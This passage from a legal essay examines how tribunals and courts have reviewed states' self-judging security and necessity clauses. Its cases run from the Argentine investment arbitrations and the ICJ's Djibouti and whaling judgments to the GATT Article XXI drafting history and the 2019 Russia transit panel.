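On 25 September 2007, the CMS committee found that the tribunal had made a manifest error of law by confusing Article XI with customary necessity. The tribunal should first have asked whether Article XI applied, because if it did, there was no breach to excuse. The committee said it would have had to reconsider the award if it were a court of appeal. But the tribunal had applied Article XI, however badly, so the committee could not annul the award on this ground. The tribunal had also failed to state its reasons for a separate finding that Argentina had not observed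 its commitments to the investor. The committee annulled only that finding, and Argentina still owed the full $133.2 million.

On 29 June 2010 the Sempra committee annulled an award with much the same flaw as the CMS award. The Sempra tribunal had said that, since Argentina did not meet the customary conditions, it did not need to examine Article XI further. The committee treated this as a failure to apply the treaty, and therefore as a manifest excess of powers. Sempra lost more than $128 million on the thin difference between applying a clause by the wrong test and not applying it, and could fairly have objected that CMS kept its award.

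A month later, the Enron committee annulled because of how the tribunal had applied the customary conditions, not because it had confused the two defences. The tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion that Argentina had other options, without deciding what "only way" means in law. It had not asked whether an alternative counts if it would have worked less well. Nor had it settled whether arbitrators should look for alternatives with hindsight or ask whether the government had reasonable grounds at the time to believe it had none. The committee annulled the findings on necessity and, as a result, the compensation.

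### Judging emergencies afterwards

The Argentine tribunals and the ICJ agree that a treaty leaves necessity to the state's own judgment only if it says so expressly. This is a reasonable default. Schill and Briese derive it from the ordinary method of reading treaties, which starts from the text, and other wording, such as "in the state's opinion", would also be enough. The rule is also easy to satisfy. After the Nicaragua judgment, the United States began to include "it considers" in its investment treaties as standard. The treaty with Argentina was concluded in 1991, five years after the judgment, so its negotiators could have known what omitting the phrase would mean.

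The objection is that judges then second-guess governments that had to act quickly on incomplete information. In *Certain Iranian Assets*, the *Dissenting opinion of Judge Sebutinde* would have accepted the American security defence. Judge Iwasawa agreed with the majority that the defence failed, but warned courts against overriding a government's security decisions in hindsight. He thought that even the trade-law test of alternatives, under which Argentina did best, was too strict for security. He proposed asking whether the measure was rational given the reasonably available alternatives that the government knew of at the time, and whether it had followed proper procedures.

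The objection is weak against the ICJ's decisions. The American security defence failed there because the United States had sent nobody to explain an embargo, had attacked platforms without showing that this was necessary for self-defence, and had frozen assets under an order that did not mention security. A fairly deferential judge could have reached the same results. The objection is much stronger against the CMS award, in which three arbitrators held a government liable partly because economists could think of other policies. Economists nearly always can, so almost any economic emergency would fail that test. Iwasawa's version would avoid most of this problem without letting the government decide for itself, because the government would still have to show what it knew and which alternatives it had considered.

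## Djibouti v. France and the whaling case: reviewing discretion and scientific judgment

The ICJ first reviewed a government's use of an express "considers" clause in 2008, in a dispute that arose from the death of a French judge. Bernard Borrel was advising Djibouti's justice ministry when his charred body was found 80 kilometres from the capital on 19 October 1995. Djibouti's investigation concluded that he had killed himself. In France, his widow and children joined the proceedings and the authorities opened a murder investigation. A former officer of Djibouti's presidential guard implicated several Djiboutians, including Ismaël Omar Guelleh, who later became president.

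French investigators asked for Djibouti's help three times under a 1986 treaty on mutual assistance in criminal cases. Djibouti agreed each time and even let them into presidential premises. In November 2004 it opened its own investigation and asked for the French case file, which filled 35 volumes. A senior official in the French justice ministry replied that he had asked for a copy to be sent to Djibouti by the end of February 2005. But French law left the decision to the investigating judge, Sophie Clément, and on 8 February she refused.

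### What France had to show

Under the treaty, a state may refuse help if it "considers that execution of the request is likely to prejudice" its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Djibouti itself called this a self-judging clause, but argued that France still had to act reasonably and in good faith. According to *Declaration of Judge Keith* (Keith, 2008), France's lawyers accepted that the doctrines of abuse of rights and misuse of power might be relevant. France had also consented to the case after Djibouti filed it. Neither side asked the judges to treat the refusal as non-justiciable, so the ruling carries less weight against a government that makes that argument.

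In *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), the International Court of Justice agreed that the clause gave France "a very considerable discretion", but held that France still had to exercise it in good faith. France had to show that its reasons were ones the treaty allowed, and that the person who made the decision had authority under French law.

The evidence of Clément's reasons was a memo she wrote when she refused to hand over the file. The file contained intelligence documents that the government had declassified for her investigation. She wrote that handing it over would indirectly deliver these documents to "a foreign political authority" and endanger France's fundamental interests and the security of its agents. To decide whether she had the authority to refuse, the judges relied on a 2006 ruling by the Paris Court of Appeal that the decision was hers alone.

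This satisfied the ICJ. The court noticed that Clément had not explained why France could not send the file with some pages removed or blacked out. Only France's lawyers had explained this, saying that information from the intelligence documents ran through the whole file. The judges did not hold Clément's omission against France.

Keith agreed with the result but thought that France had failed the good-faith test. He asked whether Clément had used her power for the treaty's purpose and without regard to irrelevant matters. In her memo she complained that Djibouti's new investigation looked like an abuse of process, and that a Djiboutian official had not answered a witness summons. Neither point concerned French security. She also did not assess what harm these particular documents could do, although she had read them. There were only 25 of them, about 50 pages in all, and the defence minister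 had not opposed handing over part of the file. The lawyer who told the Court that there were secrets throughout all 35 volumes admitted that he had not seen the documents.

Keith said he was not second-guessing France about its own security. He left the assessment of likely harm to France and asked only whether the judge had used her power for its proper purpose. His approach applies the tests of improper purpose and irrelevant considerations that Taylor took from English law. It is more convincing than the majority's test, which accepts any reason of the right kind. A government would fail the majority's test only if it were careless enough to write down a wrong reason.

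### The duty to give reasons

Another article of the treaty required a state to give reasons for any refusal. Djibouti had received only a letter of 6 June 2005, in which the French ambassador regretted that France was "not in a position to comply". France said it had sent an earlier letter citing the exception but could not prove this, so the judges disregarded it. They added that citing the exception would not have been enough, and that France owed Djibouti "some brief further explanation". Giving reasons allows the refusing state to show its good faith. It may also allow the other state to change its request. Djibouti, for example, could have asked for the file without the intelligence documents.

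France replied that Djibouti had learned the reasons anyway. Djibouti said it first saw them in July 2007, when France filed its written defence, more than two years after Clément's decision. The International Court of Justice held that a state does not fulfil a duty to give reasons when the other side discovers them during a lawsuit. It unanimously found that France had breached this duty.

The breach had almost no consequences for France. The judges treated the duty to explain and the right to refuse as separate, so France could still rely on the exception. They held that their finding was sufficient redress, and did not order France to publish its reasons because these were already public. They voted fifteen to one to reject all of Djibouti's other requests. They would not order France to send an edited version of the file, noting that they did not know what the file contained.

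A government can therefore refuse without giving reasons, explain itself once it is sued, and face only a declaration against it. But it needs a record of its reasons made at the time. Keith noted that Clément's memo was the only statement of reasons the Court could rely on, so France might have lost the main point too if she had refused as tersely as the ambassador did.

### Whaling for research

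The second case concerned a government's judgment about science. The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling created a commission that sets catch limits, and in 1982 the commission set the limits for commercial whaling at zero. Japan objected, which exempted it, but withdrew its objection in 1986. Japan began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA in the first season after the ban took effect for it, and the programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in November 2005. Australia sued Japan over JARPA II in 2010 under the Optional Clause, and New Zealand intervened.

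Japan relied on Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to restrictions "as to number" and other conditions that the government "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the commercial ban. Japan argued that the government issuing the permit was best placed to evaluate the research and had a margin of appreciation.

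In the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges accepted that a government may refuse a permit or choose its conditions. But they held that whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". They gave no argument for this, though the grammar of Article VIII supports it. The words "thinks fit" apply to the permit's conditions, while the research purpose is a requirement the permit must meet. If a government's own description were enough, any member could escape the ban by labelling its whaling as research.

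The treaty's text gives the judges less support for reviewing the number of whales, because "thinks fit" covers restrictions on number. Yet the case depended largely on how many whales Japan planned to kill. The judges used the numbers as evidence of purpose, since a government that plans to kill far more whales than its research needs probably plans to kill some of them for another reason.

### Reasonable for its own stated aims

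Japan first argued that the judges could intervene only if its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted that the decision had to be "objectively reasonable", meaning supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence. The judges asked first whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision.

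Japan passed the first step. Relying on one of its experts, Marc Mangel, Australia had proposed four criteria for scientific research:

- The research has defined and achievable objectives.
- Its methods are appropriate, and it kills whales only where nothing else will work.
- Other scientists review it.
- It does not harm whale stocks.

The judges thought these criteria mostly described what one expert regarded as well-conceived research, and they declined to write their own definition. They also refused to judge whether Japan's aims were worthwhile, or whether JARPA II was the best way to pursue them. Officials could have other motives and Japan could sell the meat, as long as the research alone justified the killing.

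JARPA II had four aims: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition among whale species, study how their stocks were divided, and improve the management of minke whales. Japan said the first two aims explained why it needed about twice as many minke whales as before, and whales from two larger species.

| Species | Planned catch per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in 2005–06; about 450 a season on average; 103 in 2012–13 |
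| Fin | 50 (10 in the first two seasons) | 18 in the first seven seasons, 10 of them in the first |
| Humpback | 50 (none in the first two seasons) | None |

Japan explained the shortfall by saying that the commission's chair had asked it to spare the humpbacks and that its main ship could not haul the larger fin whales aboard. It blamed the low minke catches on a fire and on sabotage by anti-whaling activists, while Australia blamed weak demand for whale meat. The judges found no single cause, but noted that the minke catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the sabotage Japan described.

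The shortfall hurt Japan's case mainly because Japan never changed its aims or targets. It told the Court that a smaller catch could still give useful results if the research took longer or was less precise, which made it harder to see why Japan needed 850 whales. It also said it could study fin and humpback whales without killing them, although its plan called for killing 50 of each a year.

### How many whales does a study need?

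The number of whales a study needs depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect, how precisely, and over how many years. A small change over a short period is hard to distinguish from chance, so detecting it takes more whales. Japan calculated its sample sizes with a standard equation that Australia did not challenge.

Japan wanted to track, among other things, the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. If the share starts at 90 per cent and falls at a rate of 1.5 per cent, researchers need 663 whales a year to detect the trend within six years, but only 87 a year if they can wait twelve. Over six years, detecting a rate of 1 per cent requires 1,617 whales a year, and detecting a rate of 2 per cent requires 348. The choice of rate and period therefore largely determines how many whales are caught.

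In its plan, Japan explained its chosen rate of change for only one of the six measurements behind the minke target, yet its choices consistently led to about 850 whales. Australia said that Japan had started with that number and worked backwards. The judges did not make that finding, but they found that the lack of explanation supported Australia's claim. Japan had also given inconsistent reasons for using a six-year period, a length that its own expert, Lars Walløe, called arbitrary.

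The figures for the other two species, fin and humpback whales, did not fit the plan. Japan used a twelve-year period for both, although the programme's first review would come after only six years. It set the catch at 50 of each species a year, but by its own calculations it needed at least 131 of each to detect the change it was looking for in the age at which they matured. The programme would therefore collect too little data on two of the three species whose competition it was supposed to model.

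Walløe's evidence probably did Japan as much harm as Mangel's. He thought the minke target was of the right magnitude, but did not give the Court his calculations. He conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly, and believed that the need for funding had influenced those sizes, though he did not object to this. He called the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived", partly because most of the fin whales were north of the research area. Mangel testified that a smaller minke catch could give nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute this.

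### Alternatives to killing

The judges accepted that researchers must kill whales to examine their organs and stomach contents. They treated the value of such data as a matter of scientific opinion and found that killing whales was not unreasonable in itself. They also rejected Australia's argument that Article VIII allows killing only when no other method is available. The whaling commission resolutions that Australia had relied on were not binding, and many had passed without Japan's support.

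Japan accepted, however, that it had to give the resolutions due regard, and some of them called on governments to consider non-lethal methods. It also said that it killed no more whales than it considered necessary, which implies that it had looked into the question. One judge asked what analysis it had done. Japan pointed to a one-page summary from 1997 of a disagreement among the commission's scientists, and to an unpublished 2007 paper about the earlier programme. The paper described lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research, but contained no comparison of costs. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on other methods.

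The judges also noted that JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and that Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from it, which together were based on nine whales. The International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and that Japan had broken the ban on commercial whaling and two related rules. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits and grant no more for JARPA II. The judges did not find that Japan had acted in bad faith, and saw no need to decide whether the programme resembled commercial whaling.

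### Should judges assess science at all?

The four dissenters were Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014), Owada argued that a government issuing research permits serves the convention, because the commission needs scientific data to manage whale stocks. The convention leaves the design of the research primarily to that government, and review of its scientific merit to the commission's Scientific Committee. Owada thought the ICJ should presume good faith and otherwise exercise restraint. In a passage quoted by Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, he concluded that the programme's design and implementation were by nature not a proper subject for the Court's review.

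Bennouna (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna*, likewise objected that the Court had put itself in the place of the convention's own bodies. He thought the Court should have decided whether JARPA II was commercial, and he concluded that it was not. Yusuf, in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, criticized the Court's "extraneous and undefined standard of review". He would have judged the permits by the convention and the guidelines adopted under it.

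Yusuf is right that the test of reasonableness does not appear in the convention. But Japan had more or less agreed to it by the end of the hearings, so it is hard to call the test unfair to Japan. Owada's alternative, that the ICJ limit itself to presuming good faith, has a bigger problem, because nobody could then have stopped a research programme that its government wanted to continue. The Scientific Committee can comment on a permit but cannot block it, and when its members disagree it generally does not adopt even a majority view. In 2005, 63 participants refused to take part in the review of JARPA II because the committee had not finished evaluating the first programme.

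The majority also needed less scientific knowledge than the dissenters suggest. Most of the judgment rests on points that require no expertise in whales, such as that 50 is less than 131 or that a government has no study to show. The dissenters' objection is stronger where the judges counted published papers and criticized the lack of cooperation with other institutes, since unproductive and isolated work can still be research.

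### What Japan did next

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. In October 2015 it amended its Optional Clause declaration to exclude disputes about research on living resources of the sea, or about their conservation, management or exploitation. The exclusion would almost certainly prevent a second case like Australia's. It contains no self-judging language, so the ICJ would still decide what it covers.

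A few weeks later Japan began a new Antarctic programme, under which it planned to catch only minke whales, 333 a year for twelve years. An expert panel convened by the whaling commission had already found that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. Japan caught 333 whales in each of four seasons. It then left the convention on 30 June 2019, stopped whaling in the Antarctic, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

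Japan ended JARPA II as ordered, but the judgment did not end its research whaling. The test measures a programme against aims the government sets for itself, so a government that loses can return with a smaller catch and a better-argued plan. No court decided whether Japan's new programme was reasonable.

### Honesty and reasonableness

France could easily have lost under the test applied to Japan. It would have had to explain why about 50 sensitive pages prevented it from releasing any of 35 volumes, and Clément had left no sign that she considered sending part of them. Japan had also left no sign of considering alternatives, and the judges counted this heavily against it. Japan would probably have won under the test applied to France, because it had a detailed plan with scientific aims and the judges accepted that its activities were broadly scientific. Australia would have had to prove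 that the research was a pretext. It had some evidence, such as a 2012 statement by the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency that the programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat", but the judges never had to decide what that showed about Japan's honesty.

The wording of the two treaties justifies much of this difference. Under France's treaty, the test was whether France "considers" harm likely, whereas Article VIII does not make the research purpose depend on what the government thinks. The subject also mattered, because a court cannot easily weigh the danger of releasing intelligence documents it has not seen. But Japan had submitted its research plan to the commission's scientists, and experts for both sides could check the arithmetic in front of the judges.

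## Seventy years of restraint in using the trade security exception, and its decline after 2017

The best-known self-judging clause, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), was almost never adjudicated in its first seventy years. It covers security measures relating to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, and those a government takes "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". GATT took effect in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over its rules in 1995. No panel of trade arbitrators ruled on the scope of the exception until 2019.

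### The drafting debate of 1947

Negotiators wrote the security exception for the charter of a planned International Trade Organization (ITO). The first American draft, in 1946, had no self-judging words. British delegates feared that governments would use the exceptions as a pretext for protecting their industries, so the next draft prohibited any "disguised restriction on international trade". An American delegate replied that no wording could prevent abuse "if good faith was lacking". By the summer of 1947, the Americans had moved the security exception into its own article, dropped the British safeguard, and added words that let each member judge what was necessary.

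The American delegation was divided, as Kho, McNamara and colleagues describe in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*. Officials from the military departments wanted the charter to give each member "independent power of interpretation" over security measures and to exempt those measures from dispute settlement. State Department officials thought the ITO could not survive if members could do anything they liked on the pretext of security. Most of the delegation rejected the military's wording. The United States now argues that the delegation thought this wording unnecessary because the clause already left the decision to each member. But the State Department lawyer who added the self-judging words said they covered only whether a measure was necessary.

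On 24 July 1947 the Dutch delegate, Speekenbrink, told a meeting in Geneva that he had read the draft security exception many times and still could not understand it. He thought the phrase "essential security interests" looked like "a very big loophole in the whole Charter". The Netherlands needed food, he said, and might call any support for its farmers a security measure. According to the transcript in *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018), the American delegate, John Leddy, agreed that too broad an exception would "permit anything under the sun", including commercial measures adopted "under the guise of security". But too narrow an exception would prohibit measures that countries needed, such as the trade controls the United States had imposed before it entered the war in 1941. Leddy called the text the best balance the Americans could find. The chairman added that once the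 International Trade Organization (ITO) was operating, "the atmosphere inside the ITO will be the only efficient guarantee against abuses".

The ITO never operated, because the US Congress would not approve its charter. GATT, which negotiators had meant as a stopgap, kept the clause.

The delegates had discussed a second safeguard. An American delegate said that nobody could accuse a member of violating the charter for using the exception, but that countries losing trade as a result could still seek redress. Given that assurance, Australia withdrew its objection to the clause.

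### From Czechoslovakia to Cuba

Czechoslovakia brought the first complaint in 1949, over United States export licences. The United States required licences for many exports to eastern Europe but let the same goods go fairly freely to western Europe. It said that it controlled only 200 of some 3,000 groups of goods, all for security reasons. GATT's members rejected the complaint in a single afternoon by seventeen votes to one, with three abstentions. According to the GATT Contracting Parties' *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949), the British delegate said that every country "must have the last resort on questions relating to its own security". Yet the delegates of Cuba and Pakistan also said that Czechoslovakia had not proved its facts, and proof would hardly matter if the United States were the only judge.

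The Czechoslovak delegate, Augenthaler, called the decision legally invalid and said his government was free to protect its own interests. He also predicted that if the clause could justify these export controls, a country could use it to restrict imports too, by arguing that dependence on foreign supplies undermined its security.

*National Security Provisions of the GATT Treaty as Applied to Economic Embargoes* (D'Amato, 1995), printed in the US Congressional Record, reproduces the GATT Secretariat's guide to Article XXI, which covers the episodes that followed. In 1961 Ghana defended its boycott of Portuguese goods by citing the conflict in Angola, then a Portuguese colony. It said that each country was the "sole judge" of its security needs and that a potential danger was enough to justify action. No other member commented, so this very broad reading went unchallenged, though little trade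 was at stake.

Sweden came close to fulfilling Augenthaler's prediction in 1975, when it set import quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. It argued that it had to be able to make its own footwear in wartime. Many governments doubted this justification, and Sweden ended the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in July 1977. This is the best example of the "atmosphere" working as the chairman had hoped, although Sweden took well over a year to end those quotas and may have done so for reasons other than the complaints.

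When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the European Community, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina. The Community's representative said such measures required "neither notification, justification nor approval". Argentina replied that a government using the exception had to state its security reasons. Kho and colleagues count nine participants, including the United States and the Community, that supported self-judgment or denied that GATT could decide the matter, and ten governments that opposed self-judgment at least by implication. The embargo ended in June, and that November GATT's members agreed that governments should inform each other of security measures as fully as possible.

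Three years later Nicaragua challenged the American trade embargo. Because GATT worked by consensus, the United States could set conditions, and it accepted a panel only if the panel could not "examine or judge the validity of or motivation for" its security claim. The news bulletin SUNS (1987) reported the panel's findings that the embargo had brought trade between the two countries to a standstill and had "a severe impact on the economy" of Nicaragua. But the panel could not say whether the United States had broken its obligations, and it declined to decide whether Nicaragua could claim the redress that the Americans had promised Australia in 1947. A few months earlier the ICJ had found the same embargo unnecessary, under a treaty whose security exception did not include the words "it considers".

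In 1996 the United States passed the Helms–Burton Act, which extended its sanctions on Cuba to foreign companies doing business there. The European Community, which in 1982 had claimed the right to judge its own use of the security exception, now brought a WTO complaint. A defendant could no longer block a panel, so the United States threatened to boycott this one. The two sides settled before the panel could rule. The Community's change of position suggests that governments' views on self-judgment depended partly on whether they were imposing the sanctions or affected by them.

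### Why governments held back

It is easier to explain why panels issued so few rulings on the security exception than why governments invoked it so rarely. For most of GATT's history, a defendant could refuse a panel or limit what it examined, and could then block its report. After WTO rules removed these vetoes, the parties to the Helms–Burton case settled it through diplomacy before a panel ruled. But a settlement comes after a government has imposed a measure, so it does not explain why governments imposed so few measures.

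Some officials feared setting a precedent. In 1983 Sherman Unger, the US Commerce Department's general counsel, advised that GATT would allow a proposed ban on imports from companies that broke American export controls. He still urged the government to avoid measures that would "debase the national security standard and invite corresponding measures" against American trade. His advice is good evidence of this fear because he was advising his own department, not arguing a case. In 2006 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the US Trade Representative what would stop other countries from using a self-judged exception against American exports. Van den Bossche and Akpofure (2020) answer "not much" in *The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception*.

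Fear that other countries will copy its use of the exception restrains a government only if those countries can hurt it. Czechoslovakia, Argentina, Nicaragua and Cuba could do little economic damage to the countries that restricted their trade. Sweden's quotas, by contrast, affected imports from everywhere, and many governments objected. The record therefore fits reciprocal restraint among large trading countries better than a general reluctance to use the exception.

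Alliances also meant that governments had few occasions to use the exception, which explains much of the apparent restraint. The Soviet Union never joined GATT, and most of the other large traders were American allies who coordinated their export controls with Washington. Unger noted that most of the countries subject to American security controls were communist states outside GATT. The United States owed them nothing under the agreement and needed no exception to restrict trade with them.

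The low count is also unreliable because Article XXI does not require governments to report their measures. A 1987 GATT Secretariat note, cited in Voon's *The Security Exception in WTO Law*, lists nine cases in which members had discussed measures under the clauses on military supplies and on war or emergency. But the countries that embargoed Argentina said that many others had used the exception without telling anyone. GATT's members also never formally debated the American embargo on Cuba, and Cuba only listed it in an inventory of trade barriers.

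Even so, large traders very rarely invoked the security exception to protect ordinary industries from each other, although its wording made this tempting. The United States did not always invoke it even in political disputes. When it cut Nicaragua's sugar quota in 1983, it told the GATT panel that it was invoking no exception and would not defend the cut in GATT terms, and the panel ruled against it. So there was a norm, but it was narrower than the phrase "seventy years of restraint" suggests.

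### Qatar, metals and the trade deficit

Van den Bossche and Akpofure date the end of this restraint to September 2016, when Ukraine brought a complaint over Russian restrictions on goods in transit. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and several allies cut diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar. The Emirates said Qatar's funding of terrorist organizations had forced them to act. Qatar brought WTO complaints against its neighbours, and the Emirates later brought one over Qatar's own restrictions.

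In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium under a 1962 law that allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department had found that steel imports were "weakening our internal economy" and so endangered security. The tariffs applied to close allies such as Canada and Norway, and nine WTO members filed complaints. Panels later rejected the American defence.

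In April 2025 President Trump made a still broader claim, declaring that large and persistent trade deficits were a national emergency that threatened American security. He imposed "reciprocal" tariffs of at least 10 per cent on most imports from nearly every country. Part of the argument was that the loss of factories had left the United States dependent on foreign suppliers, which is almost exactly what Augenthaler had predicted in 1949. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorize tariffs. The ruling concerned the president's powers under American law and did not settle whether a trade deficit can threaten a country's security.

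### What the counts measure

No official register lists every use of Article XXI, so the available figures all measure its use only indirectly. The clearest increase is in lawsuits. Van den Bossche and Akpofure count seven national security cases filed between September 2016 and 2020, treating the complaints about the metal tariffs as one. GATT's members had discussed only nine cases in its first four decades, and hardly any of those had reached a panel. But the number of lawsuits depends on the victim's decision to sue as well as on the defendant's behaviour, and suing became easier in 1995.

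In *Soaring Abuse of "National Security" Exceptions Has Wrecked the Multilateral Trading System*, Steil and Harding (2024) counted 95 notifications in 2024 in which governments cited national security as a reason for a technical regulation, such as a product standard. Poorer countries submitted 66 of them, up from almost none in 2019, and the products included cocoa beans and doorframes. A government that notifies others of a proposed regulation is not asking to be excused from a trade obligation, so Steil and Harding go too far in treating these notifications as abuse of the security exception. Some of the increase may only reflect how officials fill in the forms.

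WTO members also question each other's measures in committees. Questions related to national security reached a record in 2022, according to Agence Europe's *WTO highlights dangers of economic protectionism* (2023). This record may be part of a general rise in complaints. WTO Center's *WTO flags rising rifts in global trade* (2023) reports a more than ninefold increase over six years in the concerns raised at the WTO's council for trade in goods.

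The latest figures cover trade restrictions in general and do not separate out security measures. The WTO (2026) counted 333 new restrictive and similar measures in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Import measures of this kind introduced since 2009 and still in force covered 21.3 per cent of world imports, the highest share since monitoring began. Governments also introduced 466 measures that made trade easier, many of them temporary responses to the disruption around the Strait of Hormuz.

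### A weaker norm or a different world?

Some of the new cases would probably have arisen under the old norm. Russia and Ukraine were in armed conflict, and the Gulf states had broken off relations with Qatar. The drafters had such situations in mind when they wrote "war or other emergency in international relations", and the Falklands embargo was a similar measure. But the WTO's membership had changed. Saudi Arabia joined in 2005, Ukraine in 2008 and Russia in 2012, so governments with serious political conflicts now had trade obligations to each other and could sue over them.

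The American metal tariffs, by contrast, are the best evidence that the norm itself weakened. The law behind them dated from 1962, Article XXI had not changed since 1947, and Canada and Norway were still allies. The United States had become willing to treat the decline of an industry as a security problem and to accept the risk that others would copy it. Leddy had said the text was meant to prevent this use of the exception.

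Other large traders did not immediately follow. The countries that challenged the metal tariffs argued that these were really safeguards, meaning temporary protection against a surge of imports. Voon explains that this label seems designed to let them retaliate under the safeguard rules, which they could do without claiming that their own security was at risk. In 2018, at least, the norm of restraint still had some force among other countries, though it had lost its most powerful supporter.

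## Russia's transit restrictions: the 2019 WTO panel

Ukraine filed a complaint in September 2016 that led to the first ruling on the meaning of GATT's security exception. A three-member panel, chaired by former WTO Appellate Body member Georges Abi-Saab, issued its report on 5 April 2019. The panel rejected Russia's claim that it alone could decide whether the exception applied. It reviewed the transit restrictions and found that the exception covered all of them.

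### The road to Kazakhstan

Relations between Russia and Ukraine collapsed in early 2014. A new Ukrainian government took office in February after months of protest. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March, and three days later Ukraine signed the political part of an association agreement with the European Union. Fighting followed in eastern Ukraine. Several countries imposed sanctions on Russia, which responded in August by banning many foods from the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia and Norway.

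The EU and Ukraine postponed the trade part of their agreement while they negotiated with Russia. The talks failed, and the trade part took effect provisionally on 1 January 2016. That day, Russia began charging customs duties on Ukrainian goods, extended the food ban to them, and restricted their transit to Kazakhstan.

The direct routes from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan cross Russia. Russia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan all belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, which has a common customs tariff. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel examined three sets of restrictions on goods travelling from Ukraine by road or rail.

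| From | Goods | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Animal and plant products under the food ban | No transit through Belarus; entry only at designated Russian checkpoints, with permits for animal products |
| January 2016 (to Kazakhstan), July 2016 (to Kyrgyzstan) | All goods | Entry to Russia only from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards |
| July 2016 | Goods that carry a customs duty above zero, and goods under the food ban | No transit without special permission |

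Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan had to request the special permission and Russia had to approve it. Ukraine said that Russia had never done so.

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, report that the detour through Belarus added about 600 kilometres and one or two days to lorry journeys. Ukraine's exports to Kazakhstan fell by 44 per cent in 2016, to about $400 million. They had already fallen by 49 per cent in 2014 and by a third in 2015, so the new restrictions were not the only cause. The 2017 figures are better evidence of the damage, because Ukraine's exports began to recover everywhere, even in Russia, except in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

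### The text of the exception

Article XXI of GATT has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if "it considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) covers action that a member takes under the United Nations Charter to maintain international peace. Russia relied on paragraph (b), which allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must also fit one of these descriptions:

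- (i) concerning nuclear materials or the substances that yield them;
- (ii) "relating to the traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war", or to traffic in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies "a military establishment";
- (iii) "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Russia invoked item (iii). The words "it considers" appear in the opening of paragraph (b), before the list, and the governments disagreed about how much of the rest of the paragraph those words apply to.

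### What the governments argued

Russia argued that it alone could determine its security interests, what they required, and whether an emergency existed. It said the panel should therefore only note that Russia had invoked Article XXI. Its lawyers said that the WTO was in no position to decide whether states were at war, and that reviewing such decisions would interfere in a sovereign state's affairs. Russia did not try to show that its restrictions complied with GATT's rule on freedom of transit.

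Ukraine presented the case as an ordinary trade dispute and Article XXI as a defence that Russia had to prove. It argued that if nobody could review the exception, the defendant would decide the outcome of the case. Ukraine accepted that each country sets its own level of protection, but it wanted the panel to check whether there was an emergency, whether the measures had a rational connection with a real security interest, and whether Russia could "reasonably" have concluded that they were necessary. Late in the case, its lawyers replaced "reasonably" with "plausibly", a weaker word that the panel later used too.

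The United States took part as a third party. In its *Third-Party Oral Statement of the United States of America* (2018), the US Trade Representative's office argued that once a member had invoked the exception, the panel had no basis for reviewing that decision or ruling on Ukraine's claims. It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction, in the sense that the WTO had set it up and referred the complaint to it, but called the dispute non-justiciable because no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers its essential security interests to be. In practice, this position would have led to the same result as Russia's.

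No other WTO member supported Russia, according to Dreyer's *WTO report on Russia-Ukraine transit and national security disputes to test future* (2019). Singapore came closest. It considered even the existence of an emergency "inherently subjective", but still expected a member to judge this in good faith.

### How far "it considers" reaches

The panel started from the principle that a tribunal may decide whether it has jurisdiction (7.53). The WTO's rules on disputes contain no special procedure for security cases (7.56), so Russia's defence was properly before the panel. But Russia's objection depended on its reading of Article XXI(b), so the panel had to interpret the clause before it could rule on the objection.

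On the narrowest reading, "which it considers" covers only the judgment of necessity. A wider reading also lets the state define its essential security interests, and the widest lets it judge the listed circumstances too (7.63). The panel admitted that the grammar allowed the widest reading but rejected it, mainly because the list exists to limit a member's discretion and would be useless if the member could apply it as it liked (7.65). It also reasoned that whether a war exists, and whether a government acted during it, are matters of fact (7.70–7.71). If a member judged everything for itself, its trade obligations would depend on its own will, which the panel thought contrary to the agreement's purpose (7.79). In 1957, Lauterpacht had made much the same objection to France's reservation.

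The panel concluded that "which it considers" does not extend to the listed circumstances, and that Article XXI(b)(iii) is therefore not "totally 'self-judging'" (7.101–7.102). It also rejected the American argument so far as that argument relied on the clause being totally self-judging (7.103). It added that the ICJ answers legal questions even when their background is political. The older ICJ judgments on Nicaragua and the Iranian oil platforms supported neither side, because the clauses in those cases lacked the words "it considers".

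### Finding an emergency that Russia would not describe

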